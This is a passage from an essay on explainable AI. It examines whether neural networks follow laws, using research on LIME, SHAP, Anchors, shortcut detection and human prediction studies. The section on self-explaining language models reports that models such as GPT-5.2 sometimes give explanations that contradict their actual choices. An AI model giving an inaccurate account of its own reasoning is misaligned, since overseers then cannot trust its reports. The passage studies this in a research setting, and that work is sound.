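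Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model might subtract the normal value for the patient's age before estimating the risk. An attribution method would then give age a large score, and a reader might conclude that the model treats age itself as a sign of disease. If age and blood pressure were unrelated in the data, the same weights would mean that the model was adding up two separate pieces of evidence. The weights are enough to calculate the output for any patient, but explaining why training produced them also requires knowledge of the data.

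### Features that carry the same information

Conversely, a model can ignore a feature that correlates perfectly with both the label and the model's output. Suppose a table has two columns, x₁ and x₂, that both always contain the correct label, 1 or −1. Three simple models would then label every row correctly.

| Model | Formula | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
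| A | x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| B | x₂ | 1 | −1 |
| C | (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three models have zero training error, so training error gives no reason to prefer one. One training run could produce A and another B, and explanations of the two would give all the credit to different columns even though the models' outputs on the training data are the same. The models follow different laws, but their outputs differ only on inputs where the columns disagree.

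Whether an attribution reveals the difference depends on how the method fills in a feature it treats as missing. The usual version of SHAP uses values from the data, ignoring the other features. For an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, this gives all the credit to x₁ in model A and to x₂ in model B, and splits it equally in model C. Conditional SHAP instead uses values that normally occur with the known features. Since the columns are always equal in the data, either one is enough to predict the output, so each gets half the credit in all three models. Wilming and colleagues find a milder form of this mixing between features in their example, where the conditional value for the suppressor also depends on x₁.

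Conditional SHAP therefore cannot distinguish three models with different laws. The usual version of SHAP can, but only by running the models on combinations of features that never occur in the data. These tests are legitimate for a law that is supposed to cover every possible input, although some people object that the combinations are unrealistic. They are also the only tests that would separate A from B.

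Mistaking one correlated feature for another can have serious results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives the example of a criminal justice model. A poor explanation can make the model appear to depend on a person's race when it more likely depends on age, which correlates with race in one dataset.

### Testing correlation and use separately

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests the two relations one after the other. It studies language models that classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In a standard training set for this task, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. This association does not show whether a model trained on the set uses the word.

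Their procedure first uses a language model to generate simple patterns in the text, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. It keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the trained classifier predicts that label unusually often on examples where the pattern is present but the label is wrong. Finally, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the procedure measures how far the classifier's probability for the label falls.

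BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of similar design, were trained on the same examples, but of ten patterns associated with a label, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. BERT relied on patterns linked to contradiction that did not affect RoBERTa. A list of features that correlate with the correct label would have been the same for both models, so it would have misdescribed what at least one of them used. In a separate test on classifying the sentiment of texts, the procedure found patterns associated with a label but none that the classifier used.

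These tests are better evidence than correlations that the classifier uses a feature, but they do not always isolate a single feature. When an example contained several patterns, rewriting it usually removed them all, so a fall in probability that Ravuru and Srivastava credit to one pattern might be partly due to another. The tests also show only that removing a pattern lowers a label's probability on average across many examples, which does not determine the classifier's answer to any one of them.

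### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to produce a long list of suspected misleading features. People who inspect explanations by eye often have no such list. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a misleading feature that the user has not thought of.

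They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. In others they added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background. To test directly, without any attribution, whether a network had learned to use the tag, they added it to images that the network had not placed in the tagged class and counted how many moved into that class. They counted a network as flawed if more than 85 per cent moved, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

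They then examined maps from four attribution methods, not including LIME, that mark the important pixels of an image. They scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On tagged hand X-rays, the maps for the flawed network scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so a user who already suspected the tag could have found support in them. But the maps for the normal network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. With the simplest method on dog photographs, the normal network's maps scored higher (0.76) than the flawed network's (0.71).

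Someone who read these maps as showing what the network used would often have concluded that it relied on the tag when it did not. The methods may highlight a tag simply because it is conspicuous and has sharp edges. *Feature salience* (2026) tested explanations using watermarks and changes of lightness in images, and its title states a similar conclusion, that salience rather than usefulness for the task drives explanations.

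A user who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the methods produced maps for the flawed and normal networks with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. A user who has only the flawed network cannot make this comparison, and its maps cannot mark a tag that is absent from the image. The fourth method produced very similar maps for the two networks, with a score of 0.75. When the flaw was a blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even if the user knew what to look for.

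Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who were not warned about misleading features gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among participants who were warned, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples.

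This helps explain why the husky study succeeded, since the flaw was visible and many students already suspected it. But people do not necessarily object to a visible shortcut. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants who judged how well an AI system represented a scene did not seem to notice overfitting and even encouraged shortcut learning.

Other tests are more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation when the misleading feature is unknown, and concludes that some methods may be effective. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a network on images with an added marker and compares saliency maps, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel, with Grad-CAM, which combines sensitivities from a late layer into a smoother map. On marked images, 96 per cent of saliency maps and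 100 per cent of Grad-CAM maps had their strongest point on the marker. On clean images, 56 per cent of saliency maps and 92 per cent of Grad-CAM maps had their strongest point where the marker would have been.

The Grad-CAM result on clean images is impressive because the network may well use the absence of a marker as evidence, but the experimenter knew which spot to check. A user who did not know this would see a bright patch over ordinary background and have to work out what was missing. The textbook concludes that such tools can catch a shortcut only if the user knows to check for it.

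*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) warns that explanations may not show a shortcut in every image even when the model exploits it consistently, so it summarises the maps of many images. Whether it comes from one image or many, an attribution can at best suggest a feature for a law to name. Adding and removing the feature, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the tag, shows whether the model uses it.

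### Predictive features without names

Some features are invisible to people, who therefore cannot suspect that a network uses them. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that image networks rely partly on patterns that predict the correct label well but mean nothing to people. They altered each photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that made a trained network put it in a different class, and then labelled it with that class. A person would see a picture of a dog with the label "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance. The invisible alterations must have carried information that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

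Such patterns correlate with the correct label, so they meet the condition in step 3, and networks use them. They still support Páez's wider worry that nobody can identify the features a law would have to name. LIME would not help, because it works on whole patches of an image and cannot separate an invisible pattern from the visible content in the same patch.

Medical images raise the same difficulty. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans in which people cannot see it. Looking at maps one by one then helps little, because the viewer would not recognise the feature even if a map marked it. Achara and colleagues instead use correlations between attribution scores for image regions to find the regions that a shortcut is likely to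 involve. This method shows where the feature may be without identifying it.

However, a law can refer to a feature that has no everyday name, as long as there is a definite way to tell whether the feature is present. The patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested are lines of code, and a law about an image network could similarly use a program that measured an invisible pattern in a photograph. Researchers could then add the pattern to new photographs and see whether the network's answer changes as the law predicts. The program would have to measure something other than the network's own answer, because "the network answers 'cat' whenever the photograph contains whatever makes it answer 'cat'" is true of every network and explains nothing.

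The philosopher Cameron Buckner has asked whether such features, which people cannot see, are projectible, meaning fit for scientific generalisation. They might be real properties of cats, or artefacts of how cameras and networks process a scene. A lens flare, for example, is a real pattern in a photograph and shows roughly where the sun was, but it isn't an object in the landscape.

Why a pattern correlates with the label "cat" matters much more for laws about cats than for laws about the network. If the pattern came from one type of camera, it might stop predicting cats when photographers changed their equipment. The network would still respond to the pattern, so the law "this network answers 'cat' when the pattern is present" could remain true even after the pattern no longer had any connection with cats.

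### From the model to the world

Scientists who use networks to study nature often want a law about nature rather than about the model. Even when a model's output is correct, the features behind it may not cause what the model predicts. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that may affect a person's behaviour, which a model may then use to predict the condition. Treating the behaviour would change the model's output but not the genetic condition.

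Oh and Jin argue that no improvement in the model or in the explanation can close this gap. They consider three cases, the first of which is real. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping these letters between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers happened to correlate with the diagnosis. The networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals. The maps were faithful throughout, but recognising that the markers had nothing to do with the disease required knowledge of medicine and of where the images came from.

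Tests at new hospitals would not expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. Suppose that staff always position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that uses position and one that uses the lungs would then make the same predictions for every patient researchers could find. To tell the models apart, researchers would need a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They could edit an image to create one, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Oh and Jin point out that both methods rely on prior knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice. A faithful explanation could still reveal that one model uses position, but it could not show that position is irrelevant to the disease.

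In the last case, a model that matches the phenomenon on every possible input and relies on no misleading feature may still reach its results in a different way. The wolf classifier would give the same outputs whether it calculated its score with a formula or looked it up in a table of eight rows. If nature works like the formula and the model like the table, a faithful account of how the model works would be a false account of nature. A designer could force the model to follow the known causes, but Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge of those causes would then have come from the designer.

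Their conclusion applies to claims about how a phenomenon actually works. They accept that explanations of models can suggest how it might work, if other evidence supports the suggestion. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart uses theories of understanding to reach a similar position. A network can provide an understanding of why something happened only if it contains an explanation of the event, and scientists typically do not know whether it does. They can still use networks in a longer investigation to find information that an explanation needs.

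Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, are more optimistic about such investigations. They argue that the outputs of explanation methods can help scientists understand real phenomena when they form part of a research process, and that scientists should make them testable, like any other explanation. In one of their examples, from particle physics, researchers removed certain physical information from a network's data, and the network's performance collapsed. This showed which information the network had been using, but not how. Boge and Mosig also imagine applying LIME to many cases, finding a pattern in the features it marks, and inferring a mechanism that would produce that pattern.

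This is compatible with Oh and Jin's argument, because Boge and Mosig do not claim that such a method's output can explain a phenomenon by itself. Boge and Mosig differ from Oh and Jin mainly in how much they expect from the research that follows. They illustrate the value of that research with the history of scurvy. In the eighteenth century James Lind showed that lemons cured sailors of the disease, so eating lemons reliably predicted recovery. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century, for example when people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or used West Indian limes instead. Nobody could say why until chemists identified vitamin C, which explained both the cures and the failures.

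## Whether an explanation of one output holds for other inputs

Step 4 of Páez's argument against statistical laws is that the features LIME identifies for one image do not carry over to similar images. LIME's weights often do not carry over, even when they are exact. But this also happens with models that follow a simple law, and the law then determines how the weights change from one input to another.

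### What the weights imply about other inputs

LIME's weights help predict the model's score for another input only if the surrogate still fits the model there, and the weights do not show how far that fit extends.

In the wolf example, take the surrogate fitted to a photograph with all three features and the three copies that each lack one:

−0.5 + 0.6 × snow + 0.6 × fur + 0.2 × ears

For a photograph with pointed ears but no snow or thick fur, this formula gives −0.3, while the classifier gives 0.3. With the threshold of 0.5, the formula still gives the right answer, "wolf" or "not wolf", for all eight kinds of photograph, so such errors matter only to someone who wants to predict scores.

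The weights themselves also depend on the photograph. The table shows how much the score depends on each feature when the other two stay as they are. (LIME only removes features, so it would find just some of these values.)

| Photograph | Snow | Thick fur | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, thick fur, pointed ears | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Snow, pointed ears | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Thick fur, pointed ears | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
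| Pointed ears only | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Someone who learned from the top row that snow is worth 0.6 would be wrong about a short-haired dog in the same snow, so Step 4 is a good reason not to copy the weights from one photograph to another. But the changes in the weights are no evidence against a law, because the whole snow column follows from one rule, that the effect of snow is 0.6 × fur.

### Consistency and sufficiency

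Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures of how far an explanation extends. They treat an explanation as a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra". If f(x) is the model's output for input x and e(x) is the explanation of that output, then for another input x′ drawn at random,

consistency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ has the same explanation as x)

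sufficiency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′)

Suppose a classifier of landscapes labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra. Another photograph contains a zebra too, but its explanation is "contains a baobab tree". This photograph counts towards the sufficiency of the zebra explanation but not towards its consistency. (Neither measure concerns agreement between different methods, which *How can we trust opaque systems?* also calls consistency.)

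Suppose a method explains an output in the wolf example as "wolf because of snow". If all eight kinds of photograph are equally common, half of those with snow get the answer "wolf", so the sufficiency is 0.5. The consistency could still be 1, if the method gave this explanation only for photographs labelled "wolf" and explained the other snowy ones by their lack of thick fur. Sufficiency is more useful in a search for laws because it is the probability in a statistical law, in this case that photographs with snow get the answer "wolf" with probability 0.5.

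The sufficiency of "wolf because of snow", meaning the proportion of snowy photographs that the model labels "wolf", depends on the collection. If 99 of every 100 snowy photographs show thick fur, the sufficiency is 0.99, but it would fall if people added winter photographs of short-haired dogs. "Wolf because of snow and thick fur" has a sufficiency of 1 in every collection. The longer explanation also does better on Woodward's test of invariance, since the link between snow and "wolf" breaks when someone changes the fur. A high sufficiency in one collection cannot establish invariance unless the collection includes enough photographs that show snow without thick fur.

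Dasgupta and colleagues stress this dependence on the data. An explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia. In one experiment, they split a set of income records into two populations with different shares of high earners and compared the consistency of four explanation methods. Anchors, a rule-based method, had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885).

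Sufficiency also has to be weighed against coverage. "Because of snow, thick fur and pointed ears" also has a sufficiency of 1, but applies to half as many kinds of photograph as "because of snow and thick fur". At the extreme, an explanation that repeated the whole input would have perfect sufficiency and no generality, like Hempel's list of observed cases. Sampling could not confirm its sufficiency either, because a sample can test explanations only if they recur. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every input gets a different explanation, no finite sample can distinguish a method with perfect scores from one that scores 0.5.

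These measures are harder to apply to attributions. It is easy to check whether a photograph contains a zebra, but it is unclear when a list of weights applies to a new input. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assess LIME and SHAP only for consistency. LIME is not perfectly consistent, because two inputs can have the same simplified description, and so the same surrogate, but different outputs. SHAP is perfectly consistent, because its values add up to the output minus a constant, so inputs with identical values must have the same output. SHAP values still can't be used to predict the output for a new input, because calculating them requires running the model on that input.

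Exact SHAP values hardly ever recurred in tests on six datasets. The estimated consistency was at most 0.03, because any explanation that occurred only once counted as a failure. Dasgupta and colleagues then tried five ways of treating similar explanations as the same, and the best raised the estimates to between 0.35 and 0.95, depending on the dataset. How general an attribution appears therefore depends partly on how coarsely someone rounds it.

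Even if a feature has the same weight in every input, the output can differ because other features can outweigh it. Another experiment used a linear classifier of film reviews, in which each word has a fixed weight, and explained each output by the word with the largest weight in the review. When that word occurred in another review, the classifier gave the same answer an estimated 71 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when the "explanation" was just the first word of the review.

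### An impossibility theorem

People often read an attribution as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. In one study of clinical trials, researchers concluded from SHAP values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large class of methods such inferences can be no more reliable than guesses. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

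- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which is a chosen input or set of inputs for comparison.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- A rich class of models: for any behaviour near the input, the class contains models that behave that way there and follow various straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

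The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly, and has only the attribution to go on. Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly keeps the hypothesis "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it when the output falls, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. Then, whatever rule the user follows,

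specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

For example, three models score loan applicants on one feature, income, in units of 10,000 dollars. Each model's score changes linearly between the values in the table. The baseline is an income of 0, so by completeness, the attribution for an applicant with an income of 5 is the score at 5 minus the score at 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Score at 6 | Attribution at 5 |
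|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 |

Income has the same attribution in models A and B, but a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score in A and lower it in B. Models A and C respond identically to income from 4 to 6, yet income's attribution in C is zero. The general proof by Bilodeau and colleagues works the same way. They fix the function's behaviour near the input and change the function further away until the attribution takes whatever value they choose. Because of linearity, they can do this for several features at once by adding up one function for each.

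The theorem covers integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP. It does not cover the plain gradient, which measures the slope of the function at the input and is reliable for small enough changes, or LIME, which is neither complete nor linear in the sense defined above. It also does not apply to the wolf example, because the features there have only two values.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved than the functions in its proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

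They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and tested whether attributions could predict either the direction of the change in output or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. A simplified version of LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no method did so on images. The image results are weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it, because the features in the experiment were single pixels and LIME normally works with whole patches.

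Scoring groups of features might avoid some of these problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, showing that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also presents a positive result for attributions to groups. In the wolf example, a score of 0.6 for snow and fur together and 0.2 for ears, added to the starting score of 0.1, reproduces the classifier exactly.

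### Querying the model directly

The theorem shows that attributions alone can be insufficient to identify the law a model follows. It gives no reason to doubt that such laws exist, since models A, B and C each follow an exact one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs.

They work this out for the question of whether a model responds to a feature. The user tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ and concludes that the model responds if any of them changes the output by more than ε. This test never wrongly reports a response, and the probability that it detects a real one is at least

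1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For a response of 1 per cent to a 5 per cent change in one feature, with L equal to 1, five queries give a probability of about 92 per cent. The number grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark that covers ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries.

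A user who queries the model directly still needs general statements about it. Each query gives the output for one input, and the user can draw conclusions about the outputs in between only by knowing L, the limit on how fast the output can change. That limit is a generalisation about the model, although a much weaker one than a formula for its outputs.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

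If explanations of some outputs carry over to others, people who have seen them should be better at predicting the model's outputs for new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests to isolate this effect. Some earlier tests had shown people the explanation of the output they had to predict, which can give the answer away.

Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics tried to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars. In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In another test, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output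 for an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original. The models were wrong on half of the inputs, so knowing the correct label did not help students predict the outputs.

With LIME, accuracy on the income records rose by 11.25 percentage points (margin of error 8.83), from an average of about 71 per cent across all methods. On film reviews it rose by 0.99 points (margin of error 9.58), so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. None of the four other methods clearly helped on either kind of data when the two tests were combined. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

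A local explanation can fail when a few words of the input change. In one example, a network classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and LIME gave five of the review's words weights smaller than 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. Changing three of these words, for example "bittersweet" to "teary", made the output negative, which could not have been predicted from the weights. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for the altered review were right.

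Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise this design because the same people answered first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Practice is unlikely to explain all of the 11-point gain with LIME, since students who used the other methods had the same practice and gained 0.3 to 5.3 points on the same data.

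Colin and colleagues split 1,150 participants into separate groups to test six methods that highlight parts of an image, but not LIME. Over three rounds, participants studied 15 images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, maps of the highlighted parts. After each round, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps.

For a classifier that used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves, participants who saw no maps correctly predicted the output 62.9 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 84.1 per cent for those who saw Grad-CAM maps. A group that saw maps unrelated to the classifier scored 61.4 per cent, so having something extra to look at does not explain the gain. For a classifier of leaves from two plant families, the score in the last round was 78.6 per cent without maps and 86.3 per cent with the best method. For a classifier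 that often confused two species of fox, no method helped.

The husky result is direct evidence that explanations can carry over to new inputs. Participants had no maps for the new images, so they had to apply something they had learned from the explained ones. Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because they show where to look but not what to look for. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart once a map marks the background, but a map that marks a fox's ears does not show which ear shape counts towards which answer. Faithfulness measures did not predict which methods would help, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful.

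A person can also fail to learn a simple law from correct explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict the answers of a simulated AI that classified wavy lines. Under an exact rule, a peak added at a random place meant class A, and a valley meant class B. Random bumps of similar size disguised the added peak or valley, and a heatmap marked its location with varying accuracy. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials in which they still saw the heatmaps.

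| Overlap between heatmap and the important part | Average accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it shows the effect of making an explanation less accurate, not the benefit of having one. Even with perfect heatmaps, fewer than a third of participants could name the rule, and while some did very well, others scored close to chance. The model here followed a very simple law, so an explanation's failure to help people with new inputs is poor evidence that a model follows no law.

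### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in words. Unlike LIME's explanations, these come from the model under study, sometimes before it gives the answer. They often contain general reasons, and researchers can test them by prediction in the same way.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed from each other in at most two features. Most of the cases were short descriptions made from tables of data about, for example, patients or employees. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about one case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

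Every model's explanations helped, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also express the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80 to 85 per cent, for instance, would be a quarter of the possible gain. By this measure, the gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about that model as well as plausible reasons for the answer.

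But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, breaking the general rule it had given.

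The results are less encouraging for open-ended questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes by two language models. The explanations did not help any of five predictor models, which ranged from weak to strong. After further training, the two models gave more specific explanations, which helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones because the confident claims in them about what would change the answer were often wrong. Explanations may do better on tabular data because each case has a short, fixed list of features that could matter.

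Both studies used language models as predictors, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such predictors can bypass the explanations. Comparing their accuracy with and without an explanation reduces this problem, because whatever a predictor can work out by itself counts in both conditions. The comparison does not show that people would gain as much from the explanations.

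### Understanding without laws

Prediction tests also matter to Páez because they can help show whether someone understands a system. He argues that networks have no scientific explanations and proposes that researchers aim for understanding instead. Following the philosophers Kuorikoski, Ylikoski and De Regt, he holds that someone understands a system if they can correctly infer what would happen if things were different and can use the system successfully. Successful use can mean fixing, improving, profiting from or gaming the system. What someone must be able to do depends on their purpose, so a developer and a patient may need different abilities.

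Páez thinks that local methods do poorly by this standard. He cites a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which highlighted maps helped people very little in predicting a network's output for new images. He also cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which examples of changes that would alter a system's advice did not help people predict its advice in new situations. Rules helped people identify the decisive factor but did not improve their predictions either. The husky experiment and LIME's results on income records are more favourable to local methods, so the evidence is mixed.

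It is less clear that this kind of success is possible without laws. Páez argues that genuine counterfactuals need either lawlike statements with background conditions or a fully specified causal model, which fits badly with his claim that there is nothing general in a trained model. If someone correctly infers that the wolf classifier would have answered "not wolf" without the snow, the inference is correct because of how the classifier's output depends on snow and fur. A causal model does not avoid the difficulty, because it must also specify how one variable depends on others across a range of values. Whether or not this is called a law, it is the kind of generalisation Woodward requires.

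However, a person can make the inference without being able to state the generalisation. Some participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues predicted the simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Someone who can rerun a model can also answer any number of what-if questions without knowing a rule. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of tests for explanations of language models, points out that people or programs can predict outputs for familiar kinds of input by interpolating between cases they have seen. It therefore tests predictions on inputs that differ systematically from the earlier ones. In the wolf example, correct predictions for huskies in snow would be weak evidence that someone had grasped the rule, and a correct prediction for a short-haired dog in snow would be much better evidence.

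Páez also gives up factivity, the requirement that everything in an explanation be true. He prefers global surrogates, such as small decision trees, which he regards as false but "true enough" for a purpose. The linear surrogate −0.05 + 0.3 × snow + 0.3 × fur + 0.2 × ears is a good example because it gets every answer right even though all its scores are slightly off.

But this success does not depend on a falsehood. The statement "the classifier labels a photograph 'wolf' exactly when this formula gives at least 0.5" is true of all eight kinds of photograph, and it supports every what-if inference about the labels. "The formula is never wrong by more than 0.15" is also true. A useful surrogate can therefore meet the factivity requirement if its user states which outputs it predicts, how accurately and over which inputs. LIME does not specify the range of inputs, whereas some other methods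 report it as part of the explanation.

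## Explanations that state a general rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, considered it a defect that LIME does not specify which inputs an explanation applies to, and they designed a second method to fix this. *Anchors* (2018) describes a network that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. LIME explains the answer "positive" for "This movie is not bad" partly by giving "not" a positive weight, so a reader might wrongly expect "not" to count as positive in another sentence. The second method produces a rule that specifies when it applies: if a sentence contains "not" and "bad", the network almost always answers "positive".

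### Anchors

An anchor is a rule A, made up of conditions that the input x meets, whose precision reaches a chosen threshold τ:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A) ≥ τ

Here f is the model and z is a randomly altered copy of x. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly set the threshold τ to 0.95. A rule's coverage is the probability that a randomly altered copy meets it. Among the rules that reach the threshold, the method searches for the one with the greatest coverage.

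Suppose we want an anchor for a photograph with snow, thick fur and pointed ears, and all eight kinds of photograph are equally likely among the copies.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.25 | 1 |
| Pointed ears | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thick fur | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Snow and pointed ears | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Snow and thick fur | 1 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

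The search starts with no conditions and adds one at a time. It selects "snow and thick fur" because that rule reaches the threshold and covers twice as many photographs as the rule with all three conditions.

For a real model, the method has to estimate each rule's precision from samples. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule corresponds to a machine, and each pull creates a copy that meets the rule. The pull succeeds if the model repeats its original answer. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible precisions for each candidate and tests the leader and its closest rival until it can distinguish them. It carries forward the ten best candidates at each length so that one poor early choice does not spoil the search.

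The result comes with a guarantee:

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probabilities τ and δ are easy to confuse. The threshold τ requires the model to repeat its answer on at least 95 per cent of the copies that meet the rule. The value δ is the risk that an unlucky sample makes a rule below that threshold appear to meet it, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to 0.05.

### Anchors as statistical laws

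An anchor has the same form as the law in Hempel's inductive-statistical explanations, p(P | Q) = r. Q is the rule, P is the model's answer, and the anchor gives a lower limit instead of an exact r. Páez argues against statistical laws, concluding that nobody can state a true law linking a network's outputs to features. Anchors seem to be counterexamples, and they come from a post hoc method that relies on random sampling.

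However, the probability holds only for the distribution that produced the copies. For text, the method keeps the words named in the rule and replaces the others with similar words of the same part of speech. Every copy of "This movie is not bad" therefore has "not" directly before "bad", and the probability does not extend to "This movie is not only dull but bad". For tables, the method keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest of the row from real data, so the rule applies to a much wider range of inputs.

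The distribution can also change which rule is chosen as the anchor. If 99 of every 100 snowy copies showed thick fur, "snow" alone would have a precision of 0.99 and greater coverage than "snow and thick fur", so it would become the anchor. (Dasgupta and colleagues show that an anchor's precision is the same quantity as their sufficiency.) "Snow" would then be part of a true statistical law, but Hempel would not accept that law as an explanation, because we know that this photograph belongs to the narrower class with thick fur. The search does not need to look for that class once a rule has passed the threshold.

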